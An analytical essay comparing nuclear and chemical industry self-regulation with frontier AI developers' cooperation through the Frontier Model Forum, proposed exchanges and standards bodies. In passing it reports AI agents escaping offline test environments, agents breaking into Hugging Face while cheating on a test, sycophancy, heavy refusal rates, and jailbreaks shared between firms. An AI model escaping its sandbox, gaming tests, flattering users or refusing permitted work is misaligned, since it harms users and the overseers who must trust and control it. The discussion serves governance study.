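Later changes in ownership and price regulation may also have led to improvement. From the late 1990s, price-regulated utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent power producers. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) found that safety improved and the reactors generated more electricity after the sales and the end of price regulation, although some policymakers had feared that the new owners would neglect safety.

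Hausman used difference-in-differences, which compares the change at reactors that were sold with the change at those that weren't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that emergency shutdowns fell from 1.0 to 0.5 a year at the sold reactors and from 0.9 to 0.6 at the others. The estimated effect of selling would be the difference between those drops, 0.5 minus 0.3, or 0.2 fewer shutdowns a year. This assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the sales.

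Both groups belonged to INPO throughout, so if it helped them equally, its effect cancels out of the comparison and the study is about the owners' incentives. A company that sells electricity at market prices loses revenue whenever its reactor stops, and many of the failures that stop a reactor also threaten safety. Such a company may have more reason to act on what it learns from INPO. If so, the market and INPO would strengthen each other's effects.

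The size of the ownership effect is in dispute. *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* corrects several problems with the data and methods in this kind of research and finds a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns. Without 2008 and 2009, the effect is no longer statistically significant. In any case, the sales came too late to explain the improvement that David and colleagues found up to 1991.

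### Nine start-ups that could choose

New reactor companies are a better test of whether the benefits attract members, because they can still decide whether to take part. In 2026 the US Department of Energy was running a pilot programme to start new types of reactor quickly. Camacho asked the nine participating companies about INPO in April, and only one was in INPO's programme for reactor suppliers.

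| Company | Position in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Natura Resources | Already in the supplier programme |
| Oklo | Hoped to join the supplier programme, perhaps in 2026 |
| Aalo Atomics | Thought it too early to commit fully |
| Deep Fission, Last Energy | Called membership possible but did not commit |
| Radiant Industries, Terrestrial Energy | Replied without saying whether they would join |
| Antares Nuclear, Valar Atomics | Did not reply |

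An adviser to Aalo said the company first needed to understand how the NRC would oversee commercial microreactors, and would keep using best practices from INPO and other sources until then. If Aalo can already use some of INPO's practices without joining, this spillover weakens its reason to join.

Scott Morris, a consultant who used to work for the NRC, gave a more general reason. Start-ups will question anything that doesn't directly help them make money. They also haven't seen INPO make a plant more reliable, so they are more likely to regard it as red tape. The older utilities joined INPO after an accident and then saw their plants improve, whether or not INPO was the cause.

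INPO's Jeff Place replied that membership reduces costs. He said that recovering from even a very simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million. INPO spent about $1.2 million per American reactor in 2024, so preventing one such shutdown per reactor every eight years or so would cover its expenses. But this calculation suits a large reactor, because a microreactor produces far less electricity and its owner would probably lose much less from a shutdown. A company with no working reactor cannot save anything yet.

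Place also argued that the one-in-nine figure understated interest in INPO. The supplier programme had 11 reactor vendors in total, INPO had signed confidentiality agreements with seven more companies, and it was in early talks with another five. It had invited newcomers to join an advisory committee to help shape the support they received. Many of these companies want to own and run the plants they design, so they need operator training, which utilities have traditionally provided. Insurers may add pressure later, because they refer to INPO's practices when deciding whether to cover a reactor and at what price.

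Companies could evidently start a reactor without first joining INPO. According to TRTR (2026), an organisation for research and training reactors, four of the pilot reactors reached criticality by the programme's deadline of 4 July, and a fifth did so shortly afterwards. They went through a Department of Energy approval process that avoided the NRC's usual review of several years. The trade magazine POWER reported that the first was the Mark-0 from Antares, one of the two companies that had not replied to Camacho. These reactors ran at essentially zero power, so they posed far less danger than a commercial plant and their owners learned little about running one.

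TerraPower became a full operating member later that month. It was not one of the nine and was already in the supplier programme in April, so its decision is not evidence that a sceptical company changed its mind. TerraPower is building a 345-megawatt plant under an NRC construction permit and has an agreement with Meta for up to eight more by 2035. A company with those plans has much more use for INPO's training and advice than one testing a tiny reactor. It also has more to lose if an insurer or a regulator doubts its competence.

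The start-ups' reluctance therefore suggests that INPO's benefits do not attract every company at every stage, but it is weaker evidence about whether an established operator would leave. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that today's high levels of safety are possible because of INPO. Nuclear News reported that he worked there as a loaned executive from June 2024, so he is better informed than most but hardly a detached observer.

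### What members could get elsewhere

An established operator that left INPO could still get help from other groups. One is the Utilities Service Alliance, a cooperative through which some operators lend one another staff when a station is busiest. During one spring refuelling at the Cook plant in Michigan, 15 people from five other stations came to help.

The alliance also assesses safety culture. It surveys a station's staff, spends a week on site and delivers a report within a month. Stations outside the alliance have used this service, so a company that lost INPO's evaluations could probably buy a partial replacement. The alliance estimates that its benefits to members were worth $50 million in 2024 and wants to reach $100 million by 2030. Both figures come from its campaign to get members to use its services more.

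The PWR Owners Group brings together companies with pressurised-water reactors, the most common type. It pays for engineering work on problems that several plants share, and its members deal jointly with the NRC on common technical issues. The group claims a return of 30:1 in *Creating Member Value and High Return on Investment* (2022), but it calls this an average in one place and a minimum in another, so the figure is more like advertising than measurement.

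A high ratio is possible, however, because the members share the cost of work that all of them can use. No utility pays more than 13% of a general project's cost. A utility paying that maximum gets a return of nearly 8:1 if the work is worth exactly what it cost. To reach 30:1, each dollar spent on the project would have to be worth about $3.90 to that utility. A smaller contributor could reach 30:1 more easily, since it pays less for the same result.

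Membership is also fairly cheap. The charter that the PWR Owners Group (2025) adopted in March 2025 limits the American fee for 2026 to $330,000 per share. The first reactor on a site counts as one share and each further reactor as a quarter of a share, so a site with two reactors would pay at most $412,500 that year. A member leaving the group must give notice by 30 June or pay the next year's fee, and it remains responsible for its part of any optional projects it has joined.

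An operator could therefore replace some of what INPO provides, and leaving insurance aside, *o* is well above zero. Yet the American operators in both groups also pay for INPO. One reason may be that neither group has INPO's pool of event reports from every American plant. INPO's evaluations and accredited training also matter because an insurer or a regulator relies on them, and a rival would have to earn that trust to offer the same thing. Because an evaluation can either reassure or alarm an insurer, it is difficult to separate the benefits of membership from the penalties for leaving.

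### Responsible Care

The chemical industry tried to improve its members without outside inspectors. After a leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, the whole industry's reputation suffered. The share of the public with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so a careful company could do little on its own to restore its reputation.

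In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's trade association, created Responsible Care. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no required level of performance. For example, members had to reduce waste continually, but each chose its own targets. King and Lenox point out that a company could meet this requirement by using less paper in its offices.

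Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. No outsider had to check the report. A member of the association's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the programme, but it had never done so.

Responsible Care's members received some of the same benefits as nuclear operators. They attended workshops on good environmental practice, and the association held thousands of meetings and other forums a year where companies could discuss problems and leading firms could press the laggards to improve. If shared knowledge and embarrassment in front of peers were enough to make companies improve, members should have improved faster than the rest of the industry.

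In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox described a study of 1,500 chemical companies that adjusted for plant size and product type. Members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, had reduced their pollution significantly more slowly than the industry as a whole. This does not prove that the programme made them worse, because companies with poor prospects of improving may have been keener to join in order to benefit from its reputation. But the finding offers little support for the programme's benefits. King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation is difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions.

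INPO had never expelled anyone either, so expulsions alone cannot explain why nuclear plants improved so much more convincingly. More importantly, INPO sends people to inspect plants, so a nuclear operator cannot simply report that it is making progress. Nuclear plants are also more alike than chemical factories, so their lessons are easier to share, and the NRC can shut down a plant that ignores those lessons.

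Responsible Care later began to require third-party audits, according to Basta in the trade magazine Chemical Processing. That change could provide a better test than comparing two such different industries. If members began to reduce pollution faster after the audits began, while other chemical companies did not, then a lack of inspection had probably been the programme's weakness.

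## What do frontier AI developers already share with one another?

Six rival frontier AI developers already warn one another about attacks on their models and about dangerous things the models can do, through an association called the Frontier Model Forum (FMF). Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the non-profit in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. Like INPO, it does not lobby. Its director, Chris Meserole, told Congress that the forum had set up a channel for sharing information, allocated money for research and developed practices for managing risk (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). He did not list any inspections of members among its achievements.

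### The agreement of March 2025

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* dates its members' first formal arrangement for sharing sensitive information to 28 March 2025. Before that, the forum had mostly drawn attention to what its members published. For example, when Anthropic published several ways to get around a model's safeguards, the forum helped notify researchers at the other companies. Anyone could read the publication, so members gained only an earlier or clearer warning.

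According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the agreement covers three categories of information, which only members can receive. The examples in this table are invented.

| Category | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Weaknesses in a model or its safeguards | A way of phrasing requests that gets past the filters on questions about weapons |
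| Threats | People trying to break into or manipulate a model, and their methods | Internet addresses that a group used in an attempt to steal a model |
| Capabilities of concern | Things a model can do that could cause large-scale harm | A new model can break into industrial control systems that defeated earlier models |

A jailbreak is a trick that gets past a model's safeguards. Jailbreak reports resemble nuclear event reports because a jailbreak that works on one company's model may also work on another's, much as the same type of valve can stick at two plants. Reports of dangerous capabilities have no close nuclear equivalent, because a reactor doesn't turn out to have abilities its builders never expected.

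None of the categories is specifically for a developer's own failures. If an AI agent got out of its test environment, the company could probably report it under capabilities of concern, which include models acting autonomously. But the company might describe only what the model did and leave out the mistakes that let it happen, whereas INPO's event reports cover both.

All six FMF members have signed the agreement, which allows them to share information but doesn't require it. INPO's members, by contrast, must share a tentative record of their most urgent events within six business days. An FMF member could apparently read everyone else's warnings and contribute none. Voluntary sharing keeps *c* low in the condition for staying, so even modest benefits could be enough for a company to remain in the FMF, but it also gives a company little reason to report something embarrassing.

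The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) spent about a year working with its members' experts and lawyers on the scope and legal protections of its information-sharing agreement. It says its arrangements keep exchanges confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with competition law. According to the FMF's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), members may use what they receive only for safety and security. The nine permitted uses include testing models, improving safeguards and preparing for incidents.

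This is similar to INPO's rule against using its information for commercial advantage, but safety uses are harder to separate from commercial ones in AI. One permitted use is to create training data that fixes a known safety problem. The safer model may also be easier to sell to a bank or a hospital.

It is less clear what happens to information that a developer gives the government. Meserole asked for guidance on when such information might become public. A consumer group and the NRC fought over much the same question in court until 1992, when the NRC won the right to withhold INPO's reports. The FMF also argues that companies will share less if taking part could require them to report to regulators. INPO offers its members less protection than that, because it must make sure the NRC learns of any unreported violation it discovers. An AI association without such a rule might receive franker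 reports, but the public would have less reason to trust it.

### What the members have exchanged

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) announced that its members had shared information in all three categories. Its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* mentions security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The FMF says this sharing supported members' efforts to make their models safer and more secure.

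The members also used the agreement to write guidance and build test datasets for "dual-use prompts", requests, such as a question about how a virus spreads, that could come from either a legitimate researcher or an attacker. Each company has to decide how much its model should answer, and a shared set of test questions would let them compare their decisions. This work is closer to INPO's guides to good practice than to its event reports.

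However, the FMF did not say how many warnings were shared, how many each company contributed, or how quickly they arrived. In May it wrote that sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but it didn't identify any. Some secrecy makes sense, since a description of a weakness could help an attacker, but that doesn't explain the lack of a count. INPO also keeps its reports private, yet it has published the number it receives and how long stations typically take to send them.

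The most useful figure would be how often a warning from one company reveals a weakness in another's model. Suppose members exchange 200 jailbreaks in a year. If 150 of them also work on the recipients' models, the exchange is probably preventing a lot of misuse, but if only five do, it does little. The FMF's statement that members have "successfully shared" information is consistent with either result.

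If six companies contribute equally to a pool, each receives only five warnings for every one it sends. In the mid-2000s, an American nuclear station could read at least 50 reports for each one it wrote. But an AI model may serve millions of people, so even one good warning could matter a great deal.

The FMF has deliberately kept the exchange narrow because it wants to connect the teams that can fix a particular problem, and it worries that many low-value reports would hide the important ones. INPO collects reports of much smaller events, and its staff screen them for patterns. The FMF has said that near misses belong in voluntary channels like its own, but it hasn't published anything comparable to INPO's analysis of trends across plants.

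### Warnings about copied models

In April 2026 three members were using the FMF to protect their revenue as well as public safety. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported that the three companies were sharing information to detect unauthorised copying of their models. OpenAI confirmed it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the FMF declined to comment.

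The copying works through distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher" model. Companies often distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. But a competitor can also breach another company's terms of service by sending its model large numbers of requests and training on the answers. This often costs much less than building a comparable model from scratch.

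Someone trying to copy AI models might spread their requests over many accounts and several companies, so that no company sees the whole pattern. If OpenAI identifies a group of suspicious accounts and tells Google what to look for, Google may find others run by the same people. Cybersecurity companies regularly exchange information about attackers in this way.

US officials have estimated that unauthorised distillation costs Silicon Valley's AI developers billions of dollars a year in profit, according to an anonymous source who spoke to reporters. Suppose, to be cautious, that the loss is $2 billion a year and shared warnings prevent 5% of it. The companies would then gain $100 million a year between them, nearly as much as INPO spent in 2024. I would treat the estimate with caution, because the companies had not shown how much of Chinese developers' progress depended on copying, and it's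 hard to know how many customers would otherwise have paid American prices.

Meserole also argued that distillation is a safety risk because it transfers a model's abilities without its safeguards, so a copied model might help with a cyberattack when the original would refuse. If the copier then releases its model openly, anyone can run it and nobody can cut off a dangerous user. Meserole said that efforts to secure American infrastructure would be ineffective without action against this copying.

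Both arguments support the same action, so the cooperation cannot show which one persuaded the companies. It does show that fierce competitors will exchange information when each has something to gain, even while they are unsure what competition law allows. Comparing how they handle different warnings would be a better test of their motives. If members reported within a day that someone was copying a model, but took a month to report a jailbreak that didn't affect sales, it would be fairly clear that they were putting commercial interests first.

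The incentives to share these warnings differ. If Anthropic helps Google stop someone from training a copy of Google's model, Anthropic also avoids a new competitor. If Anthropic tells Google about a jailbreak, Google gets the most direct benefit. Anthropic gains mainly from a lower chance of a disaster that would harm the whole industry, a gain every other developer shares.

Losing warnings about copying may also do a developer unusual harm. A copier that three companies had blocked might turn to a fourth outside the exchange, as long as its model was good enough to be worth copying. In the condition for staying, *s* would then be negative for this benefit, because the members' success would make the outsider worse off. But a developer that gives its models away has much less to lose from copying, so these warnings would do little to keep it in an association.

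### A proposed exchange of failures

Meserole advised Congress in June 2026 to strengthen existing channels for sharing information rather than create new ones. In July, Nvidia, which designs the chips that many AI developers use, launched the Open Secure AI Alliance to build and share open AI tools for cybersecurity. On 4 August the alliance's members published plans for a new information-sharing channel, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE).

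SiliconANGLE's *Tech industry leaders join to form Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026) lists founding partners including Cisco, IBM, Salesforce, Hugging Face and the AI developer Thinking Machines Lab. The list is incomplete, but none of the FMF's six members is on it. The alliance had more than 120 organisations by the time it proposed SAFE, so many of them presumably use AI models without training the most capable ones.

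SAFE would concentrate on the failures that the FMF's categories don't clearly cover. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, the draft would have it work roughly as follows:

- An organisation confidentially reports an AI security incident or a near miss.
- Any other organisation that the incident affects gets a prompt warning.
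- Participants examine what happened, including the model, its safeguards, the tools it could use and what the people supervising it did.
- SAFE turns the lessons into guidance that organisations can apply and check.

This is the AI arrangement most like INPO's exchange of event reports. Jacob Krell, a security specialist, told the magazine he expected near misses to be the most valuable part. If an AI agent tries to get past a barrier and fails, the company has no breach to announce, so nobody else hears about it, even though another company may be running a similar agent behind a weaker barrier. Krell also pointed out that ordinary systems for reporting software flaws suit agents badly, since there may be no faulty code to repair.

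SAFE would also publish some of its results, possibly including tests, detection rules and recommended settings, which would help non-members such as hospitals and small software companies. But publishing would give companies less reason to join, because outsiders could use much of the guidance without reporting their own failures. The main benefit only members get might be the chance to take part in the analysis and learn details that SAFE left out of the published version.

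SAFE could not require anyone to report, and its supporters said they wanted shared learning without blame or enforcement. They had published an open request for proposals, and the draft called for independent governance, so that no single supplier could control the findings. The draft left open whether the leading developers, whose agents had caused the year's best-known incidents, would give their records to an exchange that Nvidia had helped start.

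### A planned standards authority

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have planned a body that would set rules for the most capable models. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who called in July 2026 for an American organisation to test such models before release. He thought industry would have to provide most of the money. In September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working on the idea with Google and Anthropic (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026).

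Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). It is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms under federal supervision. The AI companies wanted federal oversight too, but *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plan for oversight stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration.

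A more detailed account comes from 李, in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. According to this account, the White House told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more. SAFA would then:

- support outside testing of models before release
- set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
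- specify how developers should fulfil the safety promises they have already made
- approve the organisations and people who audit developers.

The first of these resembles WANO's review of a new reactor before it receives fuel. SAFA's incident rules could also supply the deadlines that the FMF's agreement lacks. But most of these functions would impose duties on members, which would increase *c*. The plan offers little comparable to INPO's expert visits, so a developer would join mainly for good standing or to avoid harsher government action.

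The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, already does some testing, but some people in the group doubted that it had enough resources. The group had not settled how the two organisations would divide the work, or announced what SAFA could do to a company that ignored its standards.

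Membership was also undecided. The planners did not expect the first round of assessments to include Meta or many developers of open models, though any of them might qualify later if their models became capable enough. SAFA would set the capability threshold, so its three founders would have a large say in which competitors had to undergo assessment, and perhaps in what it cost them.

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepted that AI needs rules but objected to the leading companies writing them. The nuclear utilities also wrote their own standards through INPO, but the NRC regulated them, and there was no reason to fear that INPO would keep rivals out of the market. A developer that had no part in writing SAFA's rules might do better to reject the whole arrangement.

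The reports disagree on some details of SAFA's history, but the September reports all describe it as a plan. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* gave the hoped-for launch date as the end of 2026 or early 2027. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* was still proposing a "starting point" for shared safety standards. SAFA had therefore probably not begun work by early December 2026.

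By then, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI had also signed a voluntary accord at the White House, on 29 September. They promised internal controls and outside assessments, and agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. These meetings could do some of SAFA's work with more companies taking part, including Meta and xAI.

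The accord is also moving faster. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that officials met the companies on 3 December and set dates for some of the promises. Each company is to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and aim to have an independent board committee meet by the end of January. If SAFA opens in 2027, the companies should have chosen their auditors before it can approve any.

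### Testing each other's models and funding research

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tried something like a peer review without an association. Each ran its own safety tests on the other's publicly available models, and both published their findings that August. Each also relaxed some safeguards so that the other could complete its tests.

OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in tests of factual accuracy. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made more mistakes. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated more readily with simulated misuse than its own models did. These models are now well out of date, but the exercise showed that developers could usefully criticize each other's work by testing each other's models.

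The exchange was much narrower than a nuclear peer review. The testers examined finished models, whereas INPO's teams watch people at work and question their managers. A developer could do well in such tests and still have poor security or ignore warnings from its staff. The two companies arranged the exchange between themselves, so it is a substitute for one of the services an association might offer, which raises *o*.

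The FMF's founders have also paid for research by others. In October 2023 they committed $10 million to an AI Safety Fund, according to DailyAI's *Big Tech AI companies launch $10 million AI Safety Fund* (2023). The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* describes the fund's main purpose as developing new ways to test models for dangerous abilities. These methods include red teaming, in which people deliberately attack a model to find its weaknesses.

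An even split would have cost each of the four companies $2.5 million. INPO's members paid more than that on average in 2007 alone, while the AI companies committed a single sum. Meserole told Congress in June 2026 that the FMF had allocated more than $10 million for security research and evaluations, a figure that presumably includes the fund. He didn't describe any results. A good new test would help every developer able to run it, so members gain little over outsiders by paying for the research, unless they see the work early.

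### What outsiders can use

Only some of these benefits would disappear for a company that left.

| Benefit | Can outsiders use it? | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FMF warnings about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities | No, though the FMF plans a trial with other frontier developers | In use |
| Warnings about copying | No; three FMF members reportedly take part | In use, but limited |
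| FMF issue briefs | Yes | In use |
| Results of the OpenAI and Anthropic tests | Yes | Complete |
| Research from the AI Safety Fund | Yes, where researchers publish it | Funded |
| SAFE's incident reports | No | Proposed in August |
| SAFE's guidance | Yes, at least in part | Proposed in August |
| SAFA's standards and approval of auditors | Undecided | Probably not yet launched |

Developers also publish a good deal of safety work on their own, and may have commercial reasons to. Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that other companies can adopt Anthropic's safety methods once it publishes them. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice persuaded them to choose Anthropic. He claims that after a few such conversations, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

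He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the argument is plausible, since researchers who worry about safety can choose among several employers. A developer might then gain more by publishing a good training method than by sharing it only with fellow members. Publishing would work less well for a new jailbreak, because attackers could use it before other developers had fixed their models.

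## What could an AI association offer that a developer cannot get alone?

A frontier AI developer can afford its own security team, reports on hackers from specialist companies and as much safety research as it likes. It would have more trouble buying a rival's frank account of an attack or an accident, because the rival has little reason to sell one. An association would probably benefit its members most by providing things that are hard to buy, such as these accounts.

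An AI association would need to give developers strong reasons to join. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) sets out three schemes for getting American developers to protect their models better, and rates the industry-run scheme as giving companies the weakest reasons to take part. But that scheme offers little besides a certificate, so a company would join mainly to avoid looking bad without one. An association that also supplied information and help might give companies stronger reasons to join.

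### Threat intelligence

Companies in many industries exchange warnings about hackers through information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs). A member that spots an attack sends in details such as the attackers' internet addresses, and the centre passes them on. The IT industry's centre has special interest groups for subjects such as data centres. Mitch and colleagues suggest adding a group for frontier AI developers, or setting up a separate AI centre if the developers clearly want it.

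Suppose hackers attack every developer in turn, in random order. If two developers share warnings, each has a 50% chance that the other is attacked first. With six members, each has an 83% chance that at least one other is attacked before it, and with 20 the chance is 95%, so most of the gain comes from the first few members. The warning also has to arrive before the hackers do. A warning that lists the hackers' internet address may be useless within days because they can switch to another, while one that describes their methods may help for months.

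More members also send more warnings. If each sends 50 a year, a company in a six-member exchange receives 250 from the other five, and a company in a 20-member exchange receives 950. Mitch and colleagues point out that a security team with more information than it can process may miss the part it needed to stop an attack.

Few companies use the existing centres as their main source of threat information. In a 2019 Ponemon Institute survey, cited by Mitch and colleagues, only 17% of respondents named ISACs or similar organisations as their main source, and 15–18% named a government programme. All the respondents worked for organisations that used threat intelligence, so lack of interest doesn't explain the low figures. A centre can still be worth joining as a second source, but *o* in the condition for staying is higher when a company gets most of its warnings elsewhere.

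A large centre can survive even if many members only read reports. If one member in five contributes, a centre with 500 members has 100 contributors. Among six frontier developers, the same proportion is about one company, which would receive nothing in return. A small association would therefore need nearly all its members to contribute, and might have to make some reports compulsory.

### Briefings from the government

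Intelligence agencies may know which foreign governments are trying to steal AI models, and a company can't easily find this out for itself. Agencies can share some of it in a "tearline", a version of a classified report that leaves out how they got the information. Mitch and colleagues describe how an exchange might work:

1. An intelligence agency writes a tearline about a campaign of deceptive emails aimed at AI developers.
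2. A lead federal agency sends it to the developers' security teams.
3. The teams search their systems for signs of the campaign and report back, even if they find nothing.
4. The lead agency combines the answers, removes the companies' names and shares the results with the intelligence agencies.
5. Developers that found signs of the campaign receive more details.

An association could do some of the lead agency's work. People interviewed by Mitch and colleagues complained that companies had to deal with too many agencies. One said the government sent too much technical data that companies could get themselves, and too few assessments to help executives decide what to spend on security. The association could collect its members' questions and put them to the agencies together.

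Newer developers would gain most, since they may lack security clearances and secure rooms for reading classified material. Microsoft and Google already take part in classified sharing. The association's staff could hold clearances, but they couldn't repeat classified details to members' uncleared employees, so members would still depend on tearlines.

The government also has good reason to warn any American developer that a foreign state is attacking it, whether or not the company belongs to an association. Brokered briefings would be convenient, but a company that left could probably still get the most urgent ones. Mitch and colleagues also recommend that agencies stage trial attacks on developers' systems and help vet their employees, and a company that left could probably still get those services too.

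### Incidents and near misses

US airlines pool safety data through the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) programme. The Flight Safety Foundation traces the programme to the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, in which government and industry used data to choose affordable safety improvements. ASIAS also links to a database of general aviation flights that the University of North Dakota built in 2013. The risk of death on US commercial flights fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008, roughly the safety team's first decade. New aircraft and regulations also contributed to the fall.

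Airlines and nuclear operators pool data because each sees few examples of a rare fault. An AI developer, by contrast, may have plenty of chances to see a rare failure but not know what to look for. If its agents carry out 5 million tasks a day and one task in 10 million goes dangerously wrong, the failure happens every two days on average. The developer could learn to recognize it from another company's report, so even one report might be worth a lot, and the pool wouldn't need hundreds of members.

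Two developers had similar failures in 2026. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had reached the internet from test environments meant to be offline, and had then entered other organisations' systems. A prompt report from whichever company noticed first might have led the other to check its own test environments, though it might have come too late.

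Only the developers can supply the first account of such a failure, and they have reason to leave out the embarrassing parts. LawAI, a legal research institute, considers companies' voluntary reports insufficient and wants the government to require incident reports and investigate serious cases. If the government then published the lessons, an association would have less to offer on major incidents. It could still collect reports of near misses too minor for the government's rules to cover.

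Aviation also has a reporting system that doesn't depend on membership. CircleID's *Safe for Whom* explains that individual reports stay confidential, but any pilot can use the database and read the bulletins. This probably makes flying safer than a members-only database would. It also means an airline can leave an association without losing access to those lessons.

### How far the comparison with reactors and airliners holds

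*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) argues that AI could benefit from consortia like those in aviation and nuclear power, which it regards as key to the two industries' safety improvements. Frontier AI companies have the expertise and money to address new risks, and voluntary initiatives could use both without overburdening the companies. The paper draws four lessons from each industry, which lead to five recommendations for consortia and two for national regulators.

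Neither nuclear power nor civil aviation relied on voluntary cooperation alone. The NRC became much stricter just as INPO was starting, and *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) describes compulsory reporting of safety events as part of the civil aviation model. These histories are better evidence for consortia working alongside regulators than without them.

AI developers also keep their designs secret, whereas many plants and airlines use the same equipment. Yet different companies' models may have similar weaknesses. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they looked for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. Mezha.Media's *OpenAI та Anthropic провели взаємну оцінку безпеки своїх моделей ШІ* reports that most of the models, though not OpenAI's o3, were sycophantic to some degree. A lesson from one company may therefore help another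 even if their models are designed differently.

Speed is a bigger difficulty. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models* notes that both companies had released newer models before they published the results. INPO gives a station 90 days to complete its record of an ordinary event, about 0.4% of the life of a reactor that runs for 60 years. If a developer replaces its model after six months, 90 days is half the model's life.

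Some lessons remain useful after a model is replaced. A developer that learns how an agent got out of a test environment can build a better environment for the next agent. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for outside audits. It warns that some conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks, and recommends continuous automated monitoring for things that change quickly and periodic reviews for governance and safety culture, which change more slowly.

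Airlines compete directly for passengers and still pool their data, and The Conversation's *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation* (2025) recommends that AI companies likewise agree not to compete on safety. But airlines buy their aircraft, while AI developers make their own models, so sharing between developers would be more like Boeing and Airbus telling each other about their design flaws. A full explanation of a failure might reveal how a developer trains its models.

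The argument for consortia is therefore stronger for lessons about how companies test, guard and supervise their models than about how they train them. Even on those topics, members would have to agree on what to count. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* points out that people disagree more about what an AI evaluation should measure than about standards for aircraft.

### Safety research

Members can share the cost of research, as nuclear operators do through their owners' groups, but they gain little over outsiders once researchers publish the results. An association would have more to offer if the research needed several companies' models. For example, a method for detecting that a model is hiding its intentions might work on one company's models and fail on another's, and no developer can test it on a rival's unreleased models without permission. Six companies would need 15 two-party agreements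 to test one another's models, but only six if each signed one with the association.

The association could also keep joint research going when two members are in a dispute. Mezha.Media reports that Anthropic blocked OpenAI's access to its tools in the same month the companies published their joint tests. Anthropic suspected that OpenAI had broken its terms of use while training models.

### Secret tests for biological and cyber risks

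Developers test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Good tests need difficult, realistic questions, and the answers may be dangerous. Specialists such as the biosafety non-profit SecureBio can supply the expertise, and governments may know about threats that they can't describe publicly.

An association could pay for one good set of questions for all its members to use. If it cost $6 million, six members would pay $1 million each and 20 members would pay $300,000 each. But adding members would also make a leak more likely. If each member has a 3% chance of leaking the questions in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 17% with six members and 46% with 20.

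The members could afford to replace a question set they knew had leaked. An unnoticed leak would be worse, because a developer might train its model on the questions, deliberately or by accident. A model that had learned to refuse those exact questions would look safer than it was. Even without a leak, a set becomes less useful as models improve and the questions become too easy to reveal differences between models.

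The association could keep the test questions and run the tests itself, and the Frontier Model Forum already plans to host safety tools. But if the model runs on the developer's computers, the developer may be able to record the questions. The association would need a copy of the model on computers it controlled, or a reliable way to stop the recording.

Keeping questions secret doesn't guarantee useful results, either. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen, a researcher at the non-profit Redwood Research, said it was very difficult to make sure that results were informative beyond the settings of the test. A shared set of questions would still let members compare models under the same conditions, which separate tests might not.

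### Expert help and staff on loan

An association could keep a team of security experts ready for emergencies. Suppose each of six developers needs such a team for two weeks a year, at random times. A team serving one developer would be idle for 50 weeks a year, while a shared team would be idle for about 40. A member that needed the shared team would have about an 18% chance of finding another member already using it. The chance would be higher if the same hackers attacked several members at once, which is when the members would need the team most.

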